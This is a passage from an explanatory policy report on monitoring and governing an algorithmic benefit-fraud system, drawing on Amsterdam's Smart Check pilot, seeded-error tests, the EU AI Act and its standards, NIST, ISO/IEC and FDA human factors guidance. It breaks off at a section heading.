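Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's test of Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens. The city changed the weights of cases in the training data, which removed much of this bias in the test.

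In 2023 the city used the revised model on all incoming applications for several months. The earlier bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others and women 22 per cent more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance that one was warranted barely changed. According to a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

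The disagreement is hard to settle because the model had replaced the old method, leaving no current cases for comparison. If the city had left a random half of the applications with its staff, it could have compared the two methods under the same conditions. The hypothetical agency plans to keep four-fifths of claims with caseworkers for this reason.

The choice of fairness measure can also decide whether a model passes. Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the measure the city had chosen. But Dutch applicants fared worse on the share of flags that were wrong, which was 39.6 per cent for them and 33.3 per cent for the others. An organisation that sees such figures before choosing its measure can choose whether the model passes.

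In March 2022, a council of citizens and interest groups had advised Amsterdam to abandon the model. The developers removed some variables in response but continued. In November 2023, the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, and the city council agreed the following April. Stopping was defensible on such mixed evidence, but no pilot can provide certainty. A better general rule would state the largest acceptable difference between groups and how confident the organisation must be that the true difference is smaller.

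### What to watch after release

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) criticises the common practice of checking average performance by hand from time to time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found that researchers widely recommend monitoring but seldom specify how often to do it or what result should trigger action. The hypothetical agency could start with these triggers and revise them after limited use:

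| Measure | Hypothetical warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 3% of claims lack pay for a fortnight, up from 1% | Withhold those recommendations and check the employers' data |
| Accuracy | Fewer than 30 of 100 randomly chosen flags prove right | Suspend notices and look for a cause |
| Overrides | Reviewers confirm under 48% or over 60% of flags | Check the results on seeded errors |
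| Review time | The median check falls from 15 minutes to 8 | Ask reviewers why, and examine their targets |
| Backlog | Five days' work is waiting | Pause new flags |
| Appeals | Three claimants win on the same ground in a fortnight | Block similar notices and reopen earlier ones |
| Harm | A wrong deduction leaves somebody unable to pay rent | Refund the money and stop similar deductions that day |
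| Groups | One group receives twice as many wrong notices per 1,000 claimants | Return that group's claims to caseworkers |

No single measure is enough to detect when a system is failing. *Validation is not enough*, a long-term study of clinical systems, found that performance could decline when the workflow changed, even without a large shift in the patient population. Some models also still ranked patients accurately even though their predicted probabilities had become unreliable. A hospital that monitored only a model's inputs or only its AUROC could miss these problems.

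Staff feedback has gaps as well. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 78.1 per cent of clinicians' ratings of the models were positive, but the ratings covered only 14.9 per cent of reports. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others, so the agreement rate is a biased estimate of accuracy.

For small groups, chance can hide a real difference. If a group in the hypothetical agency normally receives 11 wrong notices a month, the count could vary from about 5 to 17 by chance. A 50% increase would not stand out in one month, so the agency should also add up results over longer periods.

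### When true outcomes arrive late

Among the systems in *Validation is not enough*, staff typically learned within 1 to 3 days whether a deteriorating patient had gone to intensive care, while a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days. The hypothetical agency waits longer because its claimants have 90 days to appeal. It cannot judge January's notices properly until at least the end of April.

In the meantime, the agency can use a proxy, an early measure that tends to move with the true result. *AI as an intervention* suggests this for silent trials. The agency might count the claimants who send payslips that contradict the debt within two weeks. But if it made its letters harder to understand, fewer people would reply, and the proxy would improve even though the debts were no more accurate.

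A sensible rule is to allow a pause when a proxy measure gives a poor result, but to require true outcomes before expanding the system. Expanding it by mistake can lead to hundreds of people being wrongly billed, while an unnecessary pause delays some recoveries. The true outcomes also need careful interpretation, since earlier predictions may have influenced them.

The agency should compare notices of the same age. Suppose 27 people eventually win appeals against a normal month's notices, nine of them within 30 days. If 15 people win within 30 days of the next month's notices, that is well above the expected nine, even though it is below the eventual total of 27.

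### A control chart for overrides

A control chart separates ordinary variation from changes that need an explanation. The hypothetical reviewers normally confirm 324 of 600 flags, or 54 per cent. If the flags are independent and equally likely to win confirmation, three-standard-error limits are

0.54 ± 3 × √(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 600) = 0.54 ± 0.061,

or about 48 to 60 per cent. Any month with 288 to 360 confirmations falls inside them, and chance alone would produce an alarm in about one month in 370. In practice, reviewers' judgements are not fully independent, so the agency should check the limits against several months of its own results.

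One month, the reviewers confirm 396 flags, or 66 per cent. The chart raises an alarm, but two very different changes could explain it:

| Hypothetical month | Normal | More automation bias | Better flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 240 | 240 | 360 |
| Wrong flags | 360 | 360 | 240 |
| Right flags confirmed | 216 (90%) | 216 (90%) | 324 (90%) |
| Wrong flags confirmed | 108 (30%) | 180 (50%) | 72 (30%) |
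| Total confirmed | 324 | 396 | 396 |

Wrong debts rise by two-thirds in one case and fall by a third in the other. To help tell the two cases apart, the agency could add seeded errors, such as 40 flags it knows are wrong, to each month's queue. Checking them would take 10 hours. Reviewers should reject about 28 of them if their judgement has not changed, and about 20 if automation bias has grown as in the table. If the agency treats 23 or fewer rejections as a warning, and the judgements are independent, it will detect that growth about 87 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about 6 per cent of the time.

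The agency should run the seeded cases every month, since reviewers would probably notice a sudden batch after an alarm. It should leave these cases out of the chart. If the seeded results look normal, the agency should still investigate a random sample of real flags in full. The flags may have improved because the model improved, or because more claimants now have overpayments.

A steady chart can be misleading. If the model deteriorates until only 180 of its 600 flags are right, and reviewers confirm 162 of those and 162 of the 420 wrong ones, the total confirmed is still 324, although wrong debts have risen by half. The chart also doesn't show whether the normal level is acceptable. At 54 per cent, this agency wrongly bills 108 people a month, while its own release plan allows 20. If it had enforced the plan, these reviewers would never have reached full use.

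The chart is slow to detect small changes. If reviewers start to confirm 58 per cent of flags because they accept 24 more wrong ones a month, the chart will take about seven months, on average, to signal the change. By then about 160 more people will have received wrong notices. A CUSUM chart, which adds up each month's deviation from the average, usually detects such a change sooner.

### Seeded errors in airport security

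Airports already use Threat Image Projection (TIP) to mix fictional threats into screeners' live work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. Real threats are so rare that a supervisor could wait years to learn whether a particular screener would catch one, but TIP lets the supervisor measure that screener's detection rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

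The evidence that TIP helps screeners find real threats is less settled than its wide use might suggest. The EDPS gives no figures for the benefits it describes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* says the main uses so far have been training and monitoring, and treats the idea that TIP directly helps people find rare targets as a hypothesis to test. Its experiments also examine whether any benefit extends to targets that don't look like the planted ones, and whether it depends on immediate feedback.

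Poor images are another limit. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate TIP images because some have visual flaws or show implausible situations, which could make the system less effective. A screener might learn to recognise the flaw instead of the weapon, and so score well without getting better at finding real threats.

The hypothetical agency could have the same problem if every seeded flag contained an obvious typing error. Even with more varied cases, a good score would show only that reviewers catch the kinds of error the agency has thought of.

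### Stopping and going back

Operators can reduce a system's role without shutting it down. In the design Kadoury and colleagues describe, a model that breaches the fairness limits returns to silent testing, and the hospital withdraws it if the problem persists. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) recommends recalibrating a system whose error rate rises, or having clinicians return to reviewing every case.

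The hypothetical agency could let any reviewer or manager stop notices immediately if a notice goes out without evidence of pay for each fortnight. Slower signs of trouble, such as a gradual rise in appeals, could go to the board within a week. Only the board should be able to restart the system, and only after someone has explained the fault and tested the repair.

Going back also requires that the earlier procedure still works. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends testing the fallback before full use. If the agency moves its caseworkers to other jobs and deletes their guidance, switching off the model will leave nobody to choose claims. The agency could keep caseworkers in practice by having them select a small share of claims by hand each month, which would also preserve a comparison group.

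Stopping new notices does not help people who already have one. If a fault began three months before the agency found it, reviewers may have confirmed 972 debts in that time. At 45 minutes each, rechecking them would take 729 hours, about three months' work for both reviewers. The agency should therefore suspend deductions on all the affected debts immediately and start the rechecks with the claimants who have lost the most.

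### Which changes require new tests

*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* says that an organisation should consider validating a system again after changes to its models, instructions, interfaces or permissions. Some regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, let manufacturers plan certain changes in advance. The organisation still has to decide which test could reveal the harm a particular change might cause.

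- **Model:** A new version or threshold needs a replay of past cases and another silent trial. If it changes the number or type of flags, reviewers need a new test too. A supplier's contract should prohibit updates without notice, because otherwise the agency may not know that anything has changed.
- **Interface:** A silent trial cannot test a new colour, explanation or default button, since nobody sees the output. Reviewers should try the new screen on seeded cases before it goes live.
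- **Staffing:** If the hypothetical agency loses a reviewer, cuts checks from 15 minutes to 12 or sends the work to another office, it should measure detection again under the new workload.
- **Population:** Extending the system to self-employed claimants would take it outside its original scope, so the agency should treat it as a new system for that group and begin with a silent trial. A new region or a change in benefit law may also require one.

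Several minor changes can add up to a large one. If the agency adjusts the threshold in March, redesigns the screen in May and hires new reviewers in June, each change may pass its own check even though nobody has tested the three together. An annual test with real reviewers and the current model, screen and workload would check their combined effect.

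## Check the design against general AI standards and the EU AI Act

An agency that tests its reviewers every year does more than most general AI rules and standards require. A designer can check each document for feedback from outcomes, defined operating conditions, testing before release, and a test of the human reviewers. Most cover the first three in some form. Only one, a European draft, has a clause specifically on testing for automation bias. The EU AI Act requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no maximum error rate.

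### Laws, standards and guidance

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds everyone within its scope and applies directly in every member state. A company that breaches the Act's main duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

Following a harmonised standard is optional, but it makes it easier to prove compliance with the law. According to the European Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission asks a recognised standards body to write the standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's request for the AI Act standards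 limits the presumption to those requirements, so a standard on logging creates no presumption about human oversight. A provider may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

An organisation can also hire an independent auditor to certify that it follows a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence that the organisation has certain processes, but not that a particular model makes few mistakes. It also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

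A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. For example, the hypothetical benefit agency could require its software supplier to follow a named passage of the US framework described below, and refuse to pay if the supplier did not.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. But a "shall" in a voluntary standard binds only organisations that have agreed to follow the standard or claim to.

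### Which systems the AI Act covers

Most of the relevant duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that helps public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The hypothetical agency's model would therefore count as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, but not if they profile people, as the agency's model does.

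Robodebt would probably not have counted as AI under the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, whereas Robodebt applied a fixed averaging rule that officials had chosen. The Act might therefore not apply to a European agency that copied the scheme, although data protection and administrative law still would.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The draft also treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by splitting a model in two. By contrast, genuine human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

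The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. A deployer uses the system. An agency that builds a model for its own use is both. An agency that buys a model can become its provider by substantially modifying it, for example by extending a model intended for employed claimants to self-employed ones. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original provider to cooperate in such cases and, where relevant, to disclose known limitations and failure modes.

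### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed most of them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 60 (real-world testing) and, formally, Article 72 (monitoring after release) |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
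| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9, 12 to 15 and 26 for Annex III uses, such as benefits, recruitment and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment delayed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It did not delay Article 72, but that article probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

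Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed regardless of when standards are published, and advises companies not to plan for a further extension. If the standards are late again, providers will have to comply without them.

A high-risk system already in use before these duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. If the hypothetical agency launched its model in November 2027 and left the design alone, it would have until August 2030 to meet the Act's requirements on testing, logging and oversight. Claimants would face the same risk of a wrong debt in the meantime, so the agency has good reason to meet the requirements at launch.

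### What providers and deployers must do

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties, and several correspond to a duty of the provider.

| Article | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify, reduce and reassess risks, and test before release | None under this article |
| 12: logging | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
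| 13: instructions | State the purpose, accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Use the system as instructed (Article 26) |
| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assign competent, trained people with authority and support (Article 26) |
| 15: accuracy and robustness | Achieve and declare an appropriate level | Ensure that input data it controls are relevant and representative (Article 26) |
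| 60: real-world testing | Plan the test, get approval and consent, and oversee it | Help oversee a test in which it takes part |
| 72: monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance in use | Monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant (Article 26) |

The Act is fairly specific about operating conditions. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the accuracy the provider measured, the known circumstances that could change it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. Article 9 also covers foreseeable misuse. The instructions must state what computing resources the system needs, but the Act doesn't require a matching figure for reviewers' hours. That figure would be more useful to the hypothetical agency, so the agency should ask its supplier for it.

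### Testing under the Act

Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has chosen beforehand. The article does not mention simulation. The hypothetical agency could plausibly meet the wording on testing by running its model on closed files, without simulating a backlog or a gap in the employers' data.

Whether the provider must also test with reviewers depends on how one reads Articles 9 and 14 together. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including the Article 14 requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively. One reading is that a provider therefore needs evidence that people can catch the system's errors. But Article 14(4) lists things that the system must enable an overseer to do, such as override an output and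 stay aware of automation bias. A provider could argue that a working override button and a warning in the manual are enough.

The first reading fits the word "effectively" better, and the research on trained doctors who accepted planted errors suggests a warning alone does little. But the Act does not expressly require a test with real reviewers. Courts have not had to choose between the readings, because the articles do not yet apply.

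The provider also sets its own thresholds. The hypothetical agency's reviewers reject 252 of 360 wrong flags and so fail its threshold of 340, but they would have passed if the agency had set the threshold at 250. Either threshold would have been set before the test, as Article 9 requires. The agency would still have to judge the residual risk acceptable and defend that judgement if an authority examined it, but the Act gives no figure to compare the risk with.

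Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessment before release. The provider of a benefits model therefore does its own assessment, and an authority might never examine the design. A provider that wants stronger evidence can have someone independent choose the test cases and set the threshold.

Article 60 lets providers test a high-risk system on real people before release, outside the supervised programmes known as regulatory sandboxes. The provider needs an approved plan and, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, the informed consent of the people involved. The test may last up to six months and may be extended by another six. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

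Consent would complicate the hypothetical agency's limited-use stage, which covers a random fifth of claims for six months. If the agency runs that stage as an Article 60 test, it can include only claimants who agree. People with steady pay may be more likely to agree, which would make the model look better than it is. The agency could recruit volunteers first and then randomly assign each to the model or to caseworkers, but the comparison would be fair only for the kind of person who volunteers. It could instead meet the Act's requirements first and treat limited use as ordinary use, which would avoid the consent problem but require more evidence beforehand.

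It is less clear whether a silent trial needs consent. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing for the intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and a silent trial plausibly fits that definition. The agency should ask its national authority before it scores live claims.

The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 to some Annex I products, including medical devices. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states permit tests of products such as vehicles under national frameworks. These frameworks must adopt some of Article 60's conditions, but not the one requiring that decisions can be reversed, presumably because a vehicle's movements cannot be undone.

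### Reviewers and feedback under the Act

Under the EU AI Act, a deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would rule out prohibiting overrides, as managers did in Poland's employment services. "Support" could reasonably include enough time for each case, though the Act sets no minimum.

The Act is more lenient about general staff training. Article 4, as amended, requires organisations to take measures that support AI literacy, but not to guarantee any level of it. A training certificate would therefore be weak evidence that a reviewer is competent under Article 26.

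Together, Articles 9, 12, 26 and 72 describe a closed loop. The system logs events, the deployer monitors its use, and the provider analyses data from deployers and other sources and uses the results in risk management. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The loop can still miss errors, because these articles do not expressly require a deployer to establish outcome labels or investigate cases the system did not flag. Claimants may also win appeals after the agency has deleted the logs. If a claimant appeals 90 days after receiving a notice and waits four months for a ruling, the ruling arrives about seven months after the notice. An agency that kept logs only for the six-month minimum would already have deleted the relevant ones.

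Article 15 deals with feedback loops directly, but only for systems that continue to learn after release, whose providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A model that engineers retrain once a year may fall outside this wording, although Perdomo and colleagues' mathematics concerns that kind of retraining. Article 72 is broader in that monitoring must, where relevant, cover interaction with other AI systems. This could reveal the kind of damage Vaid and colleagues found when one hospital model spoiled another's data.

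The amendment also makes it easier to check for unequal treatment. A new Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. It mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs. The permission comes with safeguards and does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

### The European standards

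CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the Act. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these, EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says the standard's presumption of conformity covers Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Following EN 18286 therefore does not give a provider a presumption that its product meets the Act's human oversight requirements.

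The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, available as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), treats quality as compliance with every requirement that the Act places on providers. CEN may have changed details before publication. The draft covers verification and validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release, serious incidents, and complaints of non-compliance that lead to correction. These processes are sensible for a provider, but a quality system cannot determine an acceptable error rate if the underlying law leaves it open.

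Three other standards were still drafts in their latest public editions from 2026, and none of them gave a presumption of conformity.

The May 2026 draft of **prEN 18228**, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but expressly does not specify acceptable levels. Its contents list includes clauses on test plans, real-world testing and test reports, and on collecting information after release, reviewing it and acting on it. The public sample stops before those clauses, so it does not show how demanding they are.

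The standard defines a "test item" as a work product. Its examples are a software component, a system, a requirements document, a design specification and a user guide, but not a reviewer. A note adds that real-world testing can include a usability study, so a provider could test people, but the definitions do not require it to.

**prEN 18229-1, on logging.** CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is also a May 2026 draft. Its headings cover storage, privacy, and which events to log for monitoring after release and to help the deployer monitor the system. Another heading covers continually reassessing which events to log, which would help an agency that finds a gap in its records. No heading mentions the later outcome of a decision. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, a separate heading covers recording who took part in the review.

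**prEN 18229-3, on human oversight.** DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German standards body's edition of this draft, and DIN accepted public comments on it until 7 October 2026. Judging by its headings, it is the closest match to the design work described so far:

| Heading in the draft | Corresponding question for the hypothetical agency |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Can a reviewer act before a notice goes out? |
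| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What blocks a wrong payment if nobody can act in time? |
| Overload and conflict | What happens when 600 flags need more hours than reviewers have? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much risk may a supplier leave to the agency's own oversight measures? |
| Testing for automation bias | Do reviewers reject wrong flags? |
| Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition | Does each kind of intervention work all the way to the payment system? |

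The headings do not show which answers the draft would accept. The clause on testing for automation bias is short, as it fits on one page with at least two other headings. The contents list does not show whether the test needs real reviewers, how many errors it should contain or what share people must catch. A provider that runs the seeded-error test described earlier would have useful evidence, but should compare its method with the final version of the clause.

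The drafts are not yet fully consistent. prEN 18228 still describes part 1 of the framework as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, although part 1 now covers only logging. A provider that builds to the drafts will probably have to revise its documents.

Public access is another difficulty. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, so a claimant may have to pay to find out what oversight a supplier should provide. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness in how these standards are developed.

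### The NIST framework

The AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It has four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), each divided into numbered outcomes called subcategories.

| Subcategory | Outcome, in brief | What the hypothetical agency could show |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | The organisation documents intended purposes, users and settings | Its specification, with the limit to employed claimants |
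| MAP 3.5 | It defines, assesses and documents human oversight processes | Results from its test with real reviewers |
| MEASURE 2.3 | It demonstrates performance in conditions similar to deployment | Results at the normal workload, with the usual screens |
| MEASURE 3.3 | Users and affected communities can report problems and appeal, and this feeds into evaluation metrics | Successful appeals for each model version |
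| MANAGE 2.4 | It has ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and people responsible for them | A timed test that freezes every pending notice |
| MANAGE 4.1 | It carries out a monitoring plan that includes user input, appeals, overrides, incidents and changes | Control charts, seeded errors and a record of each response |

MAP 3.5 and MEASURE 2.3 together give good reason to run a human-in-the-loop simulation, since they concern oversight and realistic conditions, but neither requires one. An organisation could claim to have achieved both outcomes after assessing its oversight process from the written procedure and measuring the model's accuracy on recent files. The evidence in the right-hand column is better because it shows what people did.

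Under MEASURE 3.3, appeals should affect how the organisation evaluates the system, a provision missing from the AI Act articles discussed here. To follow it, Robodebt's officials would have had to take into account the tribunal rulings against averaging when they assessed the scheme.

NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so the hypothetical agency could follow every subcategory and still choose a poor threshold. NIST planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect the subcategories in the table. Because the framework may change, a contract that relies on it should name the version.

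### The ISO/IEC standards

ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, jointly publish several AI standards. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard requires risk and impact assessments, performance evaluation and corrective action. An annex lists controls, including verification and validation, monitoring in operation, event logs and use within the intended purpose.

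An organisation can leave out a control in the annex if it justifies the decision. If it includes verification, it has to document its own criteria. If the hypothetical agency documented a target of 50 per cent detection and met it, an auditor might find the process in order, even though the agency sent 180 wrong debt notices a month. A buyer who sees a certificate should therefore ask the supplier which controls it left out and what its test results were.

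ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The draft prEN 18228 instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and excludes risks that only the organisation faces. Under the ISO definition, a wrong debt that a claimant never appeals may pose little risk to an agency whose objectives are to recover money and stay within budget, but it still harms the claimant. An agency that uses ISO/IEC 23894 should therefore make correct treatment of claimants an explicit objective.

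ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. An assessment covers intended uses, foreseeable misuse, the setting and the people affected. The organisation revisits it when circumstances change. The assessment helps define operating conditions, but it does not replace testing. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies must also assess the effects of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before using them. An ISO/IEC 42005 assessment could supply material for that work, but the agency would still have to cover everything Article 27 requires.

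ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) concerns controllability, the ability of a person or another system to take control of an automated AI system. It covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control is transferred, what resources the transfer takes, and how to verify and validate these functions. For the hypothetical agency, those resources include the hours caseworkers need before they can select claims by hand again. A test could confirm that caseworkers can take control within a day, but not that they would recognise a wrong flag.

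ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems, was still under development in 2025. It is planned as guidance, so it would not by itself oblige anyone to test reviewers. Before citing it or other ISO/IEC standards in a contract, organisations should check its stage of development and the current editions of the others.

### The four questions compared

In this table, "heading" means that a public contents list includes the subject but does not show what the clause requires. If a document is voluntary, "required" applies only to organisations that claim to follow it.

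| Document and legal force in late 2026 | Feedback | Operating conditions | Testing before release | Test of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act:** binding law, with most high-risk duties still to apply | Required | Required | Required, without mention of simulation | Arguable, but not express |
| **EN 18286:** harmonised standard for Article 17 | Heading in the 2025 draft | No separate heading in the 2025 draft | Heading in the 2025 draft | No heading in the 2025 draft |
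| **prEN 18228:** draft | Heading | Heading on intended purpose and misuse | Heading | No heading |
| **prEN 18229-1:** draft | Heading on events to log | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| **prEN 18229-3:** draft | Heading on retrospective review | Headings on reaction time and overload | Heading on automation bias only | Heading on automation bias |
| **NIST framework 1.0:** voluntary guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, in conditions similar to use | Assessment of the oversight process recommended |
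| **ISO/IEC 42001:** voluntary and certifiable | Required | Required through its controls, unless justifiably left out | Required through its controls, unless justifiably left out | Not express |
| **ISO/IEC 23894:** voluntary guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Part of its life-cycle guidance | Not express |
| **ISO/IEC 42005:** voluntary guidance | Updates to the assessment recommended | Recommended | Outside its main purpose | Outside its main purpose |
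| **ISO/IEC TS 8200:** voluntary technical specification | Covers observation of the system's state | Covers the conditions for transferring control | Covers verification of control functions | Not express |
| **ISO/IEC 42105:** guidance under development in 2025 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

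## Check the design against the rules of the sector

Few general AI documents call for testing the human reviewers, but makers of medical devices and nuclear control rooms have tested equipment and its users together for decades. Banks have long compared their models' predictions with what later happened. Public administration, which includes the hypothetical benefit agency, has newer rules that focus more on who must decide than on how well they decide. The four sectors also differ in how binding their rules are and in who checks compliance.

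### Medical devices: from hazard to harm and back

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to trace how each hazard could lead to harm. The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of the harm, compares the risk with criteria it chose beforehand, and adds controls where the risk is too high. It must then verify that each control is in place and works, check that the control creates no new hazard, and evaluate the risk that remains.

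An annex to the standard splits the probability of harm into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then hurts someone. The hypothetical agency's reviewers issue 108 wrong notices a month on 10,000 claims, or about 1.1 per cent of claims. If one recipient in 10 then falls behind on rent, the notices harm about 11 people a month. A better screen would reduce the number of wrong notices, while holding deductions until after an appeal would reduce the share of recipients who fall behind on rent.

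After release, the manufacturer must collect information from production and use, and review it for safety. If a complaint reveals a new hazard, or harm turns out to be more frequent than estimated, the manufacturer returns to the risk analysis. An agency that worked this way would have to check, after a successful appeal, whether its estimate for that kind of error was still right.

The standard also ranks the controls. In the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) summary, safe design comes first, then protective measures such as interlocks and alerts, and finally information such as warnings and training. FDA ranks information last because users have to remember it or look it up, and what they learn in training fades. For the hypothetical agency, software that cannot produce a notice from an averaged income is a safe design. A lock that holds each notice until a reviewer approves it is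 a protective measure, but its value depends on the reviewer noticing wrong flags, and so partly on training and attention.

A companion standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability. The manufacturer describes the intended users, their tasks and their surroundings, and identifies the situations in which a mistake could cause harm. It tries out early designs on users to find weaknesses (formative evaluation), then tests the final design on situations selected for their potential harm (summative evaluation).

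Both standards are voluntary, but FDA recognises them. According to *Revised Human Factors Guidance*, by the consultancy Research Collective, FDA has also aligned its binding quality regulation with ISO 13485, a standard for medical-device quality systems. ISO 13485 requires a risk management process, so a manufacturer must have one but can use a method other than ISO 14971.

### What FDA expects from a test with users

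FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), issued in August, revises guidance first published in 2016. It updates definitions and moves the advice on reports to a separate document. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), another consultancy's account, found no fundamental change in what FDA expects of validation tests, so the method in the 2016 edition remains a good guide.

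The FDA's human factors validation test corresponds to the summative evaluation in IEC 62366-1. Participants represent the real users and work with the final design in realistic conditions. They perform every critical task, meaning a task where a mistake could cause serious harm. The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand. Its employees do not take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.

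Several details would improve the hypothetical agency's test with reviewers. Participants get the same training as real users, and at least an hour or so passes before the test because training fades. They can consult the manual, but nobody tells them to. FDA does not accept a validation test in which participants describe their thoughts aloud, since people do not work that way. Observers record mistakes and "close calls", in which a participant goes wrong but recovers in time. Interviews come afterwards but cannot replace observation, because people often miss their own errors.

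If a participant makes a serious mistake, FDA requires the manufacturer to show with new test data that its remedy works. A promise of more training or a clearer manual is not enough. The manufacturer also cannot leave a fixable design flaw for the next version. If serious errors persist, it must show that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the residual risk.

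In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a user with alert fatigue ignores a warning that a device is overheating because earlier warnings were false. FDA lists reducing the false alarms as a possible control, ahead of a stronger warning in the manual or more training. A benefit agency whose reviewers dismiss alerts unread could also start by reducing false alerts.

The guidance is not legally binding, but many manufacturers need FDA clearance or approval before they can sell a device, so FDA reviewers can ask for better evidence. Lenz (2026) notes in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* that manufacturers had not always known which devices needed human factors testing for a submission. The notice announcing FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* describes the guidance as a risk-based framework for deciding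 what to include.

### Why 15 participants cannot measure a small error rate

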